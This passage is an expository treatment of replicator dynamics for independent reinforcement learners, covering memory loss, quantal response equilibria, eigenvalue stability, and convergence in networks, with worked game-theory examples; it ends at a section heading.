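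It is easy to read too much into that survival, as an early application shows. In *Sato-Crutchfield formulation for some Evolutionary Games*, Ahmed, Hegazi and Elgazzar studied a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. Cooperation dies out under the replicator equation but persists when $\alpha$ is positive, and they suggest this as a theoretical explanation for cooperation among defectors. With $\beta=1$, the equation gives 27 per cent cooperation at $\alpha=1$ and less than 0.01 per cent at $\alpha=0.1$. But any action that earns 1 less than its alternative would survive at the same rate, so the model explains why forgetful learners keep choosing actions that earn less, not why they cooperate in particular.

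For a Q-learner with full updating, substituting $\alpha=\eta$ and $\beta=\eta/T$ and measuring time in units of $T/\eta$ gives

$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i}=R_i-\bar R+T(-\log x_i-H).$$

Kianercy and Galstyan obtain this form, as does *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021). Following Tuyls and his co-authors, Bloembergen and colleagues call the first part exploitation and the second exploration. Kianercy and Galstyan add that when the rewards are fixed, the learner moves so as to increase $\bar R+TH$, its average reward plus $T$ times its entropy. The temperature therefore sets how much reward the learner in effect gives up for a more even spread of choices. When other learners change the rewards, $\bar R+TH$ itself changes as the learner tries to increase it.

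### Coupling two learners

Two learners with choice probabilities $x$ and $y$ each follow an equation of this form. Sato and colleagues first write the two equations without a payoff matrix. The first learner's $R_i$ is the reward for action $i$, averaged over whatever the second learner did between updates. At this stage the equations describe two learners whose average rewards may depend on each other, but they do not yet specify a game.

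The matrix enters through two further assumptions. One is that the reward for each pair of actions is a constant. When the first learner takes action $i$ and the second takes action $m$, the first always receives $a_{im}$. This requires the external environment to change even more slowly than the learners do. The other is that the learners choose independently, so that whatever the first learner picks, the second picks $m$ with probability $y_m$. Then

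$$R_i=\sum_m a_{im}y_m=(Ay)_i ,$$

and the same reasoning gives $(Bx)_j$ for the second learner. Substituting these into the two growth rates produces the joint equations:

$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i}=\beta_X[(Ay)_i-x\cdot Ay]+\alpha_X\Big[-\log x_i+\sum_n x_n\log x_n\Big],$$

$$\frac{\dot y_j}{y_j}=\beta_Y[(Bx)_j-y\cdot Bx]+\alpha_Y\Big[-\log y_j+\sum_m y_m\log y_m\Big].$$

The coin machines again have rewards of 1 and −1, with $x_1=0.6$, $y_1=0.7$, and $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$ for both. The first machine's reward term for heads is $0.5\times(0.4-0.08)=0.16$ and its memory term is −0.016, so $\dot x_1=0.6\times0.144$, or about 0.086. The second machine's reward and memory terms are −0.06 and −0.025 respectively, so $\dot y_1$ is about −0.060. With perfect memory, the two rates would be 0.096 and −0.042. Forgetting slows the first machine, which is moving away from even choices, and speeds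 up the second, which is moving towards them.

If neither learner forgets anything and both have the same $\beta$, the memory terms vanish and a change of time unit removes $\beta$, leaving Taylor's replicator equations for two populations. The equal-$\beta$ condition matters less than the memory condition. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) notes that a learner's $\beta$ acts like a rescaling of its payoffs. Two learners with perfect memory and different values of $\beta$ therefore follow the replicator equations for the matrices $\beta_XA$ and $\beta_YB$. That game has the same Nash equilibria as the original, although the learners' trajectories can differ.

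Both derivations give the same equations, although one learner stores only probabilities and the other stores sums of rewards. *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm) derives them more directly, because its learner accumulates expected payoffs in continuous time from the start. However, *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three discrete-time models with these equations as their continuous-time limit and shows that the models can behave very differently, even in simple games with two actions.

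### The assumptions and where they enter

The two derivations make different assumptions about the learners. The table lists each assumption of the fading-memory derivation, the step that depends on it, and its role in the derivation from Cross learning.

| Assumption | Step that depends on it | Role under Cross learning |
|---|---|---|
| Many rounds per update, with fixed choice probabilities | replacing single rewards by $R_i$ | none; a small $\eta$ does the averaging |
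| Learning slow compared with play | replacing differences by derivatives | needed, as $\eta\to0$ |
| Averages taken per use of an action | writing $\dot Q_i=R_i-\alpha Q_i$ | none |
| External environment slower than learning | replacing rewards by constants $a_{im}$ | needed for a fixed matrix |
| Independent choices | writing $R_i=(Ay)_i$ | needed |

Later papers often shorten this list. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) goes from Q-learning to the replicator equation in three steps: continuous time, small experimentation and a "mean-field simplification". It then uses the equation in place of simulated learners. Small experimentation means a temperature near zero, which removes the entropy term. The mean-field step replaces random outcomes with averages. It has to cover most of the rest of the list, but it doesn't show that the learners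 must average their rewards in a particular way.

Sato and colleagues assume slow change only in the external environment, meaning the rules that set the rewards, and not in the other learners. The learners may all change at similar speeds, as long as none of them changes within a batch. The reward table may even drift at the same speed as the learners, in which case the equations keep their form but $A$ and $B$ vary with time. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* instead describes the usual order of speeds as one in which the other agents' choices change more slowly than the agent's own. That cannot be true of every agent at once, since each of two learners would have to be slower than the other.

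Agents can make correlated choices even when they know nothing about each other. The lack of a global view of the group therefore doesn't guarantee independence, although Sato and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. Suppose both coin machines pick heads half of the time, using the same random number generator and the same starting number. Their picks always match, so the first machine wins every round, whereas $(Ay)_1$ predicts an average of zero. A modeller can guarantee separate sources of randomness in a simulation, but would have to check for them among traders who all read the same news.

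### Why the average must be per use

The assumption about averages is the least visible of the five. Sato and colleagues work through the limit for two learners in their Appendix A. They define a marker $\delta_{im}$ that is 1 in rounds when the first learner takes $i$ and the second takes $m$, and 0 otherwise. They then average $\sum_m\delta_{im}r_{im}$ over the batch and use the law of large numbers to replace the result with $\sum_m a_{im}y_m$, which is $R_i$.

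With independent choices, though, the pair $(i,m)$ occurs in a fraction $x_iy_m$ of all rounds. An average over all rounds is therefore

$$\sum_m x_iy_m\,a_{im}=x_i\,(Ay)_i ,$$

which is smaller than $R_i$ by the factor $x_i$. The two agree only if the average runs over the rounds in which the learner took action $i$. Just before the formula, the appendix has the phrase "when action $i$ is chosen", which suggests this reading. Yet the same formula lets the remembered value fade in every round, so its two parts need different counts: rewards per use, and fading per round.

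In 1,000 rounds between the coin machines with $x_1=0.6$ and $y_1=0.7$, the first machine picks heads about 600 times. It wins about 420 of those rounds and loses about 180, for a net total of 240. Dividing this total by the 600 rounds in which it picked heads gives 0.4, the value the equations require, while dividing by all 1,000 rounds gives 0.24. For tails, the two averages are −0.4 and −0.16, so dividing by all rounds shrinks the average more for the less common action.

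An independent learner can meet the requirement by following the batch procedure that Kianercy and Galstyan assume. It can also divide each reward by the probability of the action that earned it, a method that Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe for players who see only their own payoff. An action with probability 0.1 then gets updates ten times as large in about a tenth of the rounds, so the two factors cancel on average. The division is always defined under the softmax rule because no probability is exactly zero. A learner that uses neither method keeps the extra factor $x_i$ in its value equation and follows different joint equations.

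Cross learning does not need the correction because the factor $x_i$ in its replicator equation comes from how often each action is chosen. In softmax learning, the exponential already produces that factor, so without the correction the frequency of choice would introduce an extra $x_i$.

### More than two learners

The extension to $S$ learners adds an equation for each. If learner $s$ takes action $i$ with probability $x_i^s$, then

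$$\frac{\dot x_i^s}{x_i^s}=\beta_s(R_i^s-\bar R^s)+\alpha_s(-\log x_i^s-H^s),\qquad s=1,\dots,S,$$

where $\bar R^s$ and $H^s$ are that learner's own overall average reward and entropy. Only $R_i^s$ connects one learner to the others. With fixed rewards and independent choices, it is the average over every combination of the others' actions. For three learners with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$, the first has

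$$R_i=\sum_{m,l}a_{iml}\,y_mz_l .$$

The payoff matrix has become a three-dimensional table, and all three learners must now choose independently of one another.

Sato and colleagues describe a game with three coins in which the result depends on whether the number of heads is even. Say the first learner gets 1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd, while the other two pick heads with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. If the first learner picks heads, it wins when the other two differ, which happens 46 per cent of the time, so heads earns −0.08 on average and tails earns 0.08. If either of the other two switches to picking heads half the time, both averages become zero regardless of what the remaining learner does, so one learner's influence on another can depend on a third.

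In practice, the size of the reward table limits how many learners this approach can handle. With ten learners and two actions each, every learner has a table of 1,024 rewards, and each added learner doubles that number. Sato and colleagues consider such all-to-all interaction impractical to analyse and unrealistic for large natural groups. They suggest networks in which each learner plays only with its neighbours. On a line, a learner that plays a two-action game against each of its two neighbours needs eight rewards, however long the line is.

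### Whether a game emerges

Sato and Crutchfield conclude from the derivation that "a game dynamics emerges" as a description of the group's behaviour, even though the agents have no knowledge of a game. Ahmed and colleagues soon restated this as a "collective game" that arises between agents through their interaction with the environment. Their wording makes it sound as though learning creates the game.

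The game enters the derivation when the rewards become constants $a_{im}$ and $b_{jn}$. In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player and a reward for every combination of actions, and all of these are in place after that step. Making the rewards constant is an assumption about the environment and does not follow from any property of the learners.

Suppose we change the reward table so that each coin machine earns 1 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever the other does. The derivation still holds and still gives a pair of equations with matrices $A$ and $B$. But $(Ay)_i$ no longer depends on $y$, so the two equations separate into independent learning problems. The machines' learning rule and their ignorance of each other are unchanged, so whether they are in a strategic situation depends entirely on the table.

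The derivation shows that the table governs the learners' movement even if they don't know it. Sato and colleagues write that their agents "have no knowledge of a game in which they might be playing", only a short-sighted model of the environment, which reaches them through their own rewards. The appendix recovers the case of a lone learner by giving it a partner that always takes the same action, so for the learner, a fixed partner is equivalent to none. With perfect memory, the group follows the path that evolutionary game theory gives for two populations playing $A$ and $B$, even though neither learning rule includes the other learner's payoffs or probabilities.

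The learners therefore move as if they were playing the game only in a restricted sense. Each learner shifts gradually towards whatever currently earns more than its average and anticipates nothing, whereas a player who knew that the second machine picks heads 70 per cent of the time would switch to heads at once and might expect the second machine to respond. Forgetting weakens the resemblance further because it pulls the learner towards even choices whatever the payoffs are. In the 2004 paper, Sato and colleagues are more careful than to say "emerges" and write that the group's behaviour "can be interpreted as game dynamics". They also say that the payoff matrices describe the group only if the external environment changes very slowly.

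Since the table is part of the environment, whoever sets the rewards also sets the game. Norman relies on this in simulations of two firms that use Cross learning to choose pricing rules for a prisoner's dilemma. Without intervention, the algorithms learned to collude. When Norman applied a system of taxes to their profits, the same algorithms reached a competitive outcome, although they received information about the taxes only through the change in their own rewards.

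## Finding the points where learning settles

The joint equations give the direction in which a group of learners is moving at any moment. To find where the group could stop, a modeller sets every growth rate to zero and solves for the choice probabilities. Each solution is a *rest point*, where the equations predict no further change. Since real learners are never exactly at such a point, the modeller must also check whether small deviations from it shrink or grow. To do this, the modeller replaces the equations near the rest point with linear ones and examines the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix.

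### Rest points with and without forgetting

With perfect memory, the probability of an action stops changing if it is zero or if the action earns the learner's overall average. All Nash equilibria meet this condition, but so do many other points. A learner that always takes the same action has nothing to compare it with, so every combination of such learners is at rest. For example, two learners that always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma are at rest, although each would earn more by defecting. This point is unstable because the probability of defection grows once it is above zero.

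Memory loss changes the condition. Rewards and forgetting now balance for two actions when $\log(x_i/x_j)=(R_i-R_j)/T$, with $T=\alpha/\beta$. Since this holds for every pair of actions,

$$x_i=\frac{e^{R_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T}} .$$

The formula resembles the softmax rule, but it contains current average rewards instead of remembered values. Each learner's $R_i$ depends on the other learners' probabilities, which must satisfy formulas of the same kind, so all the formulas have to be solved together. Economists call a solution a logit *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 for players of limited rationality. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* proves that every game has at least one such equilibrium when all temperatures are positive, and that these equilibria are exactly the rest points at which every action has positive probability.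 Points where each learner always takes a single action are also rest points, but Kianercy and Galstyan show that in two-action games they are unstable at any positive temperature.

At a rest point with memory loss, the growth equation gives

$$R_i-\bar R=T(\log x_i+H).$$

The left-hand side is what a learner would gain by switching entirely to action $i$. Since $\log x_i$ is never positive and the entropy $H$ is at most $\log n$ for $n$ actions, no learner can gain more than $T\log n$ by switching. With two actions and $T=0.1$, that is less than 0.07. As $T$ falls to zero, the possible gain vanishes, so any point the rest points approach is a Nash equilibrium. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest such gain as an exact measure of how far a quantal response equilibrium is from being a Nash equilibrium. The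 measure is in units of reward and can be zero even at a high temperature. For example, if the learners come to rest choosing every action with equal probability, all their actions earn the same, so the rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In a common version of the game, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner 0. If the other learner cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $3p$ and defecting earns $5p+(1-p)=1+4p$. Defection is ahead by $1+p$ whatever the other learner does. When both learners have the same temperature, they come to rest at the same $p$, which satisfies

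$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(1+p)/T}} .$$

At $T=1$ this becomes $p=1/(1+\exp(1+p))$. Rearranging cannot isolate $p$, but repeated substitution finds it quickly. A first guess of 0.5 gives 0.182, then 0.235, 0.225 and 0.227, where it stays. So the equations predict that each learner will keep cooperating about 23 per cent of the time. The predicted cooperation rate is 43 per cent at $T=5$, 10 per cent at $T=0.5$, and 0.6 per cent at $T=0.2$, which is close to the Nash equilibrium in which both always defect.

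At $T=1$ each learner earns about 1.63 on average, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium, because the other sometimes cooperates. Either could raise its own average to 1.91 by always defecting, and this gain of 0.28 matches the formula above. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) shows that someone who controls the learners' temperatures can sometimes get them to settle in a state with a higher total reward than the best Nash equilibrium.

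The prediction depends on the softmax rule. Kianercy and Galstyan contrast the prediction with earlier work on ε-greedy Q-learning, in which a learner usually takes its highest-valued action and otherwise picks at random. From some starting points, two such learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma kept alternating between different patterns of play and never settled. Even a softmax Q-learner may take a very different path to the same rest point if it updates only the chosen action.

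A recent result appears to contradict the prediction that defection dominates at low temperatures. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, prove that a replicator equation can eliminate an action that is better against everything the opponent might do. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, all paths that start with some probability on each action end in mutual cooperation. This happens because their model scores an action by $\sum_m a_{im}\log y_m$ instead of its average reward $\sum_m a_{im}y_m$. The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so larger payoffs lower an action's score. For the same reason, a game in which cooperation is the better action for both players ends in mutual defection.

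This does not change what the equations predict for independent learners. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' model, a single agent plans by simulating an opponent, and the logarithms measure how well each action's payoffs, treated as a forecast, fit the simulated behaviour. An independent learner's rewards average to $(Ay)_i$, without a logarithm. For independent learners, the paper confirms the usual result that both end up defecting. Its model has no memory loss, so it does not affect the figure of 23 per cent either.

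### Reading stability from the eigenvalues

For two learners with two actions each, one coordinate per learner is enough. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the first and second learners take their first actions, and let $u=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $v=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The equations for log-ratios become

$$\dot u=\beta_X(aq+b)-\alpha_Xu,\qquad \dot v=\beta_Y(cp+d)-\alpha_Yv .$$

Here $aq+b$ is how much more the first learner's first action earns than its second, with $a=a_{11}-a_{12}-a_{21}+a_{22}$ and $b=a_{12}-a_{22}$. The constants $c$ and $d$ are the second learner's counterparts, computed from the entries of $B$.

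Near a rest point, a small change in $v$ changes $q$ by $q(1-q)$ times as much. The Jacobian, the matrix that shows how each rate responds to each coordinate, is therefore

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-\alpha_X & \beta_X\,a\,q(1-q)\\ \beta_Y\,c\,p(1-p) & -\alpha_Y\end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are

$$\lambda=-\frac{\alpha_X+\alpha_Y}{2}\pm\frac12\sqrt{(\alpha_X-\alpha_Y)^2+4\beta_X\beta_Y\,ac\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)} .$$

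If both eigenvalues have negative real parts, small deviations die out and the rest point is stable. A positive real part means some deviations grow. An imaginary part $\omega$ means the learners circle the point with period $2\pi/\omega$.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, $a$ and $c$ are both −1. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ for both learners, the eigenvalues at the rest point are about −0.82 and −1.18, so the learners approach 23 per cent cooperation without circling it.

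Matching pennies behaves differently. Sato and colleagues use a version in which the first learner wins 0.5 when the two picks differ and loses 0.5 when they match, while the second wins 0.3 on a match and loses 0.3 otherwise. The roles are thus the reverse of those of the two coin machines. With $p$ and $q$ as the probabilities of heads, heads is ahead of tails by $1-2q$ for the first learner and by $1.2p-0.6$ for the second. Both leads are zero at $p=q=\tfrac12$, and so are the memory terms. The rest point therefore stays at even choices at every temperature. With $\beta=1$ for both learners,

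$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-\alpha_X&-0.5\\0.3&-\alpha_Y\end{pmatrix}.$$

With perfect memory the eigenvalues are $\pm\sqrt{-0.15}$, or about $\pm0.387i$. The learners circle the equilibrium about once every 16 units of time, neither approaching it nor moving away. When the real part is zero, the terms dropped during linearisation could make the learners spiral inward or outward, but in this game a conserved quantity keeps the loops closed. The period of 16 is accurate only for small loops. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that under average rewards the period grows without limit as the loops approach the edges of the square.

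With $\alpha_X=0.02$ and $\alpha_Y=0.01$, the real part becomes −0.015 and the imaginary part hardly changes. The learners now spiral inwards, and their distance from even choices halves every 46 units of time, which is nearly three turns.

The matrix and eigenvalues printed in the 2004 paper contain different factors, including $1+\log2$, because the paper treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as independent. The two must add up to one, so any change in one requires an equal and opposite change in the other. The printed formulas would double the period to about 32 and make the real part −0.013. The signs are the same, so the paper's conclusion that forgetting makes the equilibrium stable still holds.

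Eigenvalues describe the dynamics only near a rest point. For two learners with two actions, Kianercy and Galstyan give an argument that covers all starting points. In the coordinates $u$ and $v$, every area shrinks at the constant rate $\alpha_X+\alpha_Y$. If the learners could repeat a closed loop forever, the region inside it would map onto itself and keep the same area, which contradicts the shrinking. Because rewards are bounded, $u$ and $v$ also stay bounded, so every path must converge to a rest point. Yang and colleagues note that the 2011 paper stated this convergence without a full proof, and they supply one.

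The argument also settled a disagreement over whether Q-learning can cycle forever in games of this kind. Tuyls and two co-authors had reported lasting cycles, but Kianercy and Galstyan believe they mistook slow convergence for cycling. The two are easy to confuse. If both memory-loss rates in the example above were 0.001, the learners would circle about 43 times before halving their distance from the rest point.

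The argument fails when each learner has three or more actions. Volumes still shrink, but a loop in four-dimensional space does not enclose a volume, so forgetful learners playing rock–scissors–paper can cycle indefinitely or move chaotically.

Adding a third learner causes a separate difficulty. In the three-coin game, when one learner chooses both sides equally often, a second learner has no net influence on the third. So when all three choose evenly, the Jacobian's diagonal entries are the negatives of the memory-loss rates, and its other entries are zero. With perfect memory, all three eigenvalues are zero, and the linear equations don't determine the motion.

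If only one of the three learners forgets, the rest points form two crossing lines. On each line, the forgetful learner and one of the others choose heads half the time, while the remaining learner can have any probability of heads. Sato and colleagues found that the group moves towards a point on these lines, so its final state depends on where it started. In two-player matching pennies, by contrast, one forgetful learner is enough to make both players choose heads half the time, because the real part of the eigenvalues is then minus half the forgetful learner's memory-loss rate.

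### Several rest points, and how they merge

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and matching pennies, two learners with the same positive temperature can settle at only one point, but coordination games can have several. Kianercy and Galstyan use a stag hunt, in which two hunters earn 6 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the one hunting hares earns 3 and the other earns nothing. The game has three Nash equilibria: both always hunt the stag, both always hunt hares, or each hunts the stag 40 per cent of the time.

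If the other learner hunts the stag with probability $p$, the stag is ahead of hares by $5p-2$. With equal temperatures, the rest points satisfy

$$\frac{5p-2}{T}=\log\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

The left side is a straight line in $p$ that gets steeper as $T$ falls. The right side is an S-shaped curve that runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so the line always crosses it at least once, and crosses it three times if it is steep enough. Solving the equation at three temperatures gives the following probabilities of hunting the stag.

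| Temperature | Near "always hares" | Unstable point between | Near "always stag" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.33 | 0.997 |
| 0.7 | 0.117 | 0.23 | 0.985 |
| 0.8 | none | none | 0.973 |

At low temperatures the three rest points lie near the three Nash equilibria. The outer two are stable, and the middle one is unstable because it has a positive eigenvalue. Learners that start with the same probability end up near "always hares" if they begin below the middle point and near "always stag" if they begin above it. As the temperature rises, the hare point and the unstable point move towards each other. They meet at a probability of about 0.18 when $T$ is about 0.73. One eigenvalue is zero at that temperature, and both points disappear above it.

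At $T=0.7$ a pair of learners can remain at 12 per cent stag hunting indefinitely. A slight rise in temperature removes that rest point, and the pair moves to about 98 per cent. Lowering the temperature again does not bring the pair back, because the stag point is stable at every temperature.

Yang and colleagues work through a similar case, a game in which both learners want to match each other's action but value the two possible matches differently. The first learner starts out taking its first action 5 per cent of the time. The researchers raise that learner's temperature until only one rest point is left, then lower it to its original value of about 1. The learner ends up taking that action 99.7 per cent of the time. They propose such temporary changes as a cheap way to move a group out of a poor equilibrium, since nobody has to keep paying the learners to stay in the new one.

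The method can also lead learners to the worse equilibrium. According to Kianercy and Galstyan, the rest point that survives is generally the one near the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is where both players choose the action that earns more against a partner who picks each action half the time. Against such a partner, hunting stag earns 3 and hunting hares earns 2.5, so in this game the surviving equilibrium is also the better one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a stag hunt in which a successful stag hunt pays 5 and hunting hares always pays 3. Hunting hares is then risk-dominant, although both hunters would earn more by hunting stag together. The stag's lead is $5p-3$, which makes the rest points a mirror image of those in the table. Raising the temperature past 0.73 would therefore remove the stag point and leave both learners hunting hares most of the time.

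A game with only one Nash equilibrium can have more than one rest point when the learners' temperatures differ. Kianercy and Galstyan show this with a class of games in which one learner has an action that is always better and the other does best by coordinating with the first. In one such game, the first learner's first action earns it 11 or 1, depending on whether the second learner takes its first or second action, and its second action always earns 0. The second learner earns 1 if both take their first actions, 4 if both take their second actions, and 0 otherwise. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to take their first actions.

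Suppose the first learner has a temperature of 2 and the second a temperature of 0.1. If the second learner nearly always takes its second action, the first learner's first action pays only 1 more than its second action, so the first learner takes it 62 per cent of the time. The second learner's own first action would pay better only if that figure were above 80 per cent, so the second learner keeps to its second action. The pair can therefore settle far from the Nash equilibrium. If the first learner's temperature fell to 0.5, it would take its first action at least 88 per cent of the time, above the 80 per cent threshold, and this extra rest point would disappear.

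Kianercy and Galstyan suggest that experimenters use such games to work out how their subjects learn. Once subjects have settled, experimenters can infer much more about their exploration from their average behaviour in a coordination game than in matching pennies, where the rest point is the same at every temperature.

### Convergence in networks of learners

With more learners, it helps to assume that rewards come from pairwise games along the links of a network. Each learner uses the same choice probabilities against all its neighbours and adds up the rewards. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* considers networks in which the learners' rewards always sum to zero once each learner's reward is multiplied by its own fixed positive weight. The simplest example is matching pennies with stakes of 0.5 and 0.3, where weights of 0.3 and 0.5 make the sum zero. If all temperatures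 are positive, such a network has exactly one quantal response equilibrium, and the learners converge to it from any starting point where every action has a positive probability.

The proof measures how far each learner is from the equilibrium $x^*$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(x^*\Vert x)=\sum_i x_i^*\log(x_i^*/x_i)$, which is zero only when $x=x^*$. For each learner, this quantity changes partly because of rewards and partly because of exploration. The reward parts cancel when weighted and added up, because one learner's gain is another's loss. With $\beta=1$ for every learner $k$ and weights $w_k$, what remains is

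$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_k w_kD(x_k^*\Vert x_k)=-\sum_k w_kT_k\big[D(x_k^*\Vert x_k)+D(x_k\Vert x_k^*)\big].$$

Every learner therefore converges to the equilibrium, and their total distance from it shrinks exponentially, at a rate no slower than the lowest temperature. This bound does not depend explicitly on the number of learners.

This result holds only if all the learners explore. The paper tests this on a chain of seven learners, each of which gains by matching the next one and by differing from the previous one, with a fixed player at each end. The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. In 100 runs without exploration, the odd-numbered learners always settled on the same action, while the even-numbered ones ended up with different probabilities each time. When only the first three learners explored, the outcomes for the fourth and sixth still varied between runs. When all seven explored,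 every run reached the same point. Lowering all the temperatures slowly enough would then take the group close to one particular Nash equilibrium, in effect selected by exploration.

Outside zero-sum networks, a positive temperature may not be enough. In 2023 Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras showed that Q-learners converge in any game if they explore enough, but the amount they required grew with the number of learners. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues refined this for networks. In their result, the learners converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium if every learner $k$ satisfies

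$$T_k>\delta_k\,|\mathcal N_k| ,$$

where $|\mathcal N_k|$ is its number of neighbours and $\delta_k$ is the most that one neighbour, by changing its action, can alter the reward of any of the learner's actions. Learners outside the neighbourhood do not count, however many there are.

A second condition depends on how far each pairwise game is from zero-sum. Let learners $k$ and $l$ have payoff matrices $A^{kl}$ and $A^{lk}$, and let $\sigma$ be the largest value of the matrix norm $\lVert A^{kl}+(A^{lk})^{\top}\rVert_2$ over all links. This norm is zero when the pairwise game is zero-sum. It is enough for every temperature to exceed $\sigma/2$ times the largest number of neighbours any learner has. If every link carries the same game, the number of neighbours can be replaced by the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. For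 $N$ learners, these quantities are as follows.

| Network | Largest number of neighbours | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 |
| Star (one learner linked to all others) | $N-1$ | $\sqrt{N-1}$ |
| Everyone linked to everyone | $N-1$ | $N-1$ |

In simulations of two three-action games known for not settling, the lowest temperature at which the learners converged did not change with $N$ on a ring, rose roughly in proportion to $N$ in the fully connected network, and rose more slowly on a star.

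These conditions are sufficient but can require far more exploration than necessary. In the first stag hunt, a partner's switch can change the reward for hunting the stag from 6 to 0, so the first condition requires a temperature above 6, although the second rest point disappears at 0.73. Subtracting each column's average from the payoff matrix lowers the required temperature to 2.5 without changing the learning. The conditions are therefore more useful for showing how the required exploration grows with the network than for choosing a temperature.

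In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) estimate how learning behaves in typical games rather than in the worst case. They draw payoffs at random, with a chosen correlation between the rewards of linked learners, and give every learner the same number of neighbours. In the limit of very many actions, they derive a boundary between stable and unstable learning that depends on the temperature, the correlation and the number of neighbours, but not on the total number of learners. The further the games are from zero-sum, the more the learners need to explore for learning to be stable.

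Hussain and Belardinelli checked the boundary in simulated games with 50 actions per learner. Adding learners to a ring made no difference, but adding them to a fully connected network raised the temperature required. Learning was somewhat less stable in the simulations than the theory predicts, which they attribute to runs that were still converging when they ended at 75,000 steps.

*Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) extends the simulations to random networks, in which each pair of learners is linked with a fixed probability. The required temperature rises with the number of learners, and rises faster when links are more likely. This fits the earlier results, because the average number of neighbours is the link probability times $N-1$, which grows with the group. A larger group can keep the same level of exploration only if its members do not gain neighbours as it grows.

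More exploration makes convergence easier to guarantee, but it usually moves the rest point away from the Nash equilibria. To reduce this gap, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues start with exploration temperatures high enough for convergence, then repeatedly lower the temperature of whichever learner has the most to gain by switching strategy. They stop when the group no longer settles. In 500 random games on rings of 15 learners, this procedure brought the final behaviour closer to a Nash equilibrium. It requires a coordinator that can observe every learner's probabilities and set every temperature, which independent learners cannot do for themselves.

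## Recognising cycles and chaos

If a group of learners has not settled after a long simulation, it may be approaching a rest point slowly, repeating a cycle, or moving chaotically. In chaotic motion, tiny differences in where the learners start lead to completely different behaviour later. These cases can look much the same in a plot of the choice probabilities, so telling them apart takes measurement. For zero-sum games with perfect memory, it helps to begin with a quantity that never changes.

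### A distance that stays constant

In zero-sum games, exploration steadily shrinks the learners' distance from equilibrium. Learners with perfect memory have no exploration term, and their distance stays the same. Take a zero-sum game, $B=-A^{\top}$, with an equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$ in which both learners use every action. The constant quantity is

$$E=\frac{1}{\beta_X}D(x^*\Vert x)+\frac{1}{\beta_Y}D(y^*\Vert y),$$

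where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the convergence proof, which Sato and colleagues call relative entropy. For the first learner, the growth equation gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta_X}\frac{d}{dt}D(x^*\Vert x)=-\frac{1}{\beta_X}\sum_i x_i^*\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i}=x\cdot Ay-x^*\cdot Ay .$$

The second learner contributes $y\cdot Bx-y^*\cdot Bx$, which equals $x\cdot Ay^*-x\cdot Ay$ because $B=-A^{\top}$. The terms in $x\cdot Ay$ cancel, which they would not do without the division by $\beta$, and the sum is

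$$\frac{dE}{dt}=x\cdot Ay^*-x^*\cdot Ay .$$

When the second learner plays $y^*$, all the first learner's actions earn the same, so $x\cdot Ay^*$ does not depend on $x$. Likewise, $x^*\cdot Ay$ does not depend on $y$. Both therefore equal $x^*\cdot Ay^*$, so $dE/dt=0$.

$E$ is zero only at the equilibrium, so learners that start anywhere else keep the same positive $E$ forever and never get there. As one learner moves closer to its equilibrium probabilities, the other moves farther from its own. If one reaches them for a moment, the other must be at its farthest. The learners also stay away from the edges of the state space, because $E$ would become infinite if any probability fell to zero.

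Their time averages nevertheless converge to the equilibrium. Without memory loss, the log-ratio of two actions changes at the rate $\beta_X[(Ay)_i-(Ay)_j]$. Integrating from the start to time $t$ and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\frac1t\left[\log\frac{x_i(t)}{x_j(t)}-\log\frac{x_i(0)}{x_j(0)}\right]=\beta_X\big[(A\bar y)_i-(A\bar y)_j\big],$$

where $\bar y$ is the second learner's average behaviour up to time $t$. Since no probability gets close to zero, the log-ratios stay within fixed limits and the left-hand side shrinks to zero. In the long run, the second learner's average behaviour therefore makes all the first learner's actions equally rewarding. If the game has only one equilibrium that uses every action, this condition identifies $y^*$. The same argument for the second learner's log-ratios gives $x^*$.

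*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a result justifies a long trajectory as a whole, not the behaviour at any particular moment. It also notes that a simulation in discrete steps drifts away from the equilibrium instead of staying the same distance from it. To avoid this drift, Sato and his co-authors simulate the zero-sum case with a symplectic integrator, a numerical method designed for conservative equations like these. Anyone repeating their work can calculate $E$ along the run, since a steady rise in $E$ would indicate an error in the simulation.

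### Rock-scissors-paper with rewards for ties

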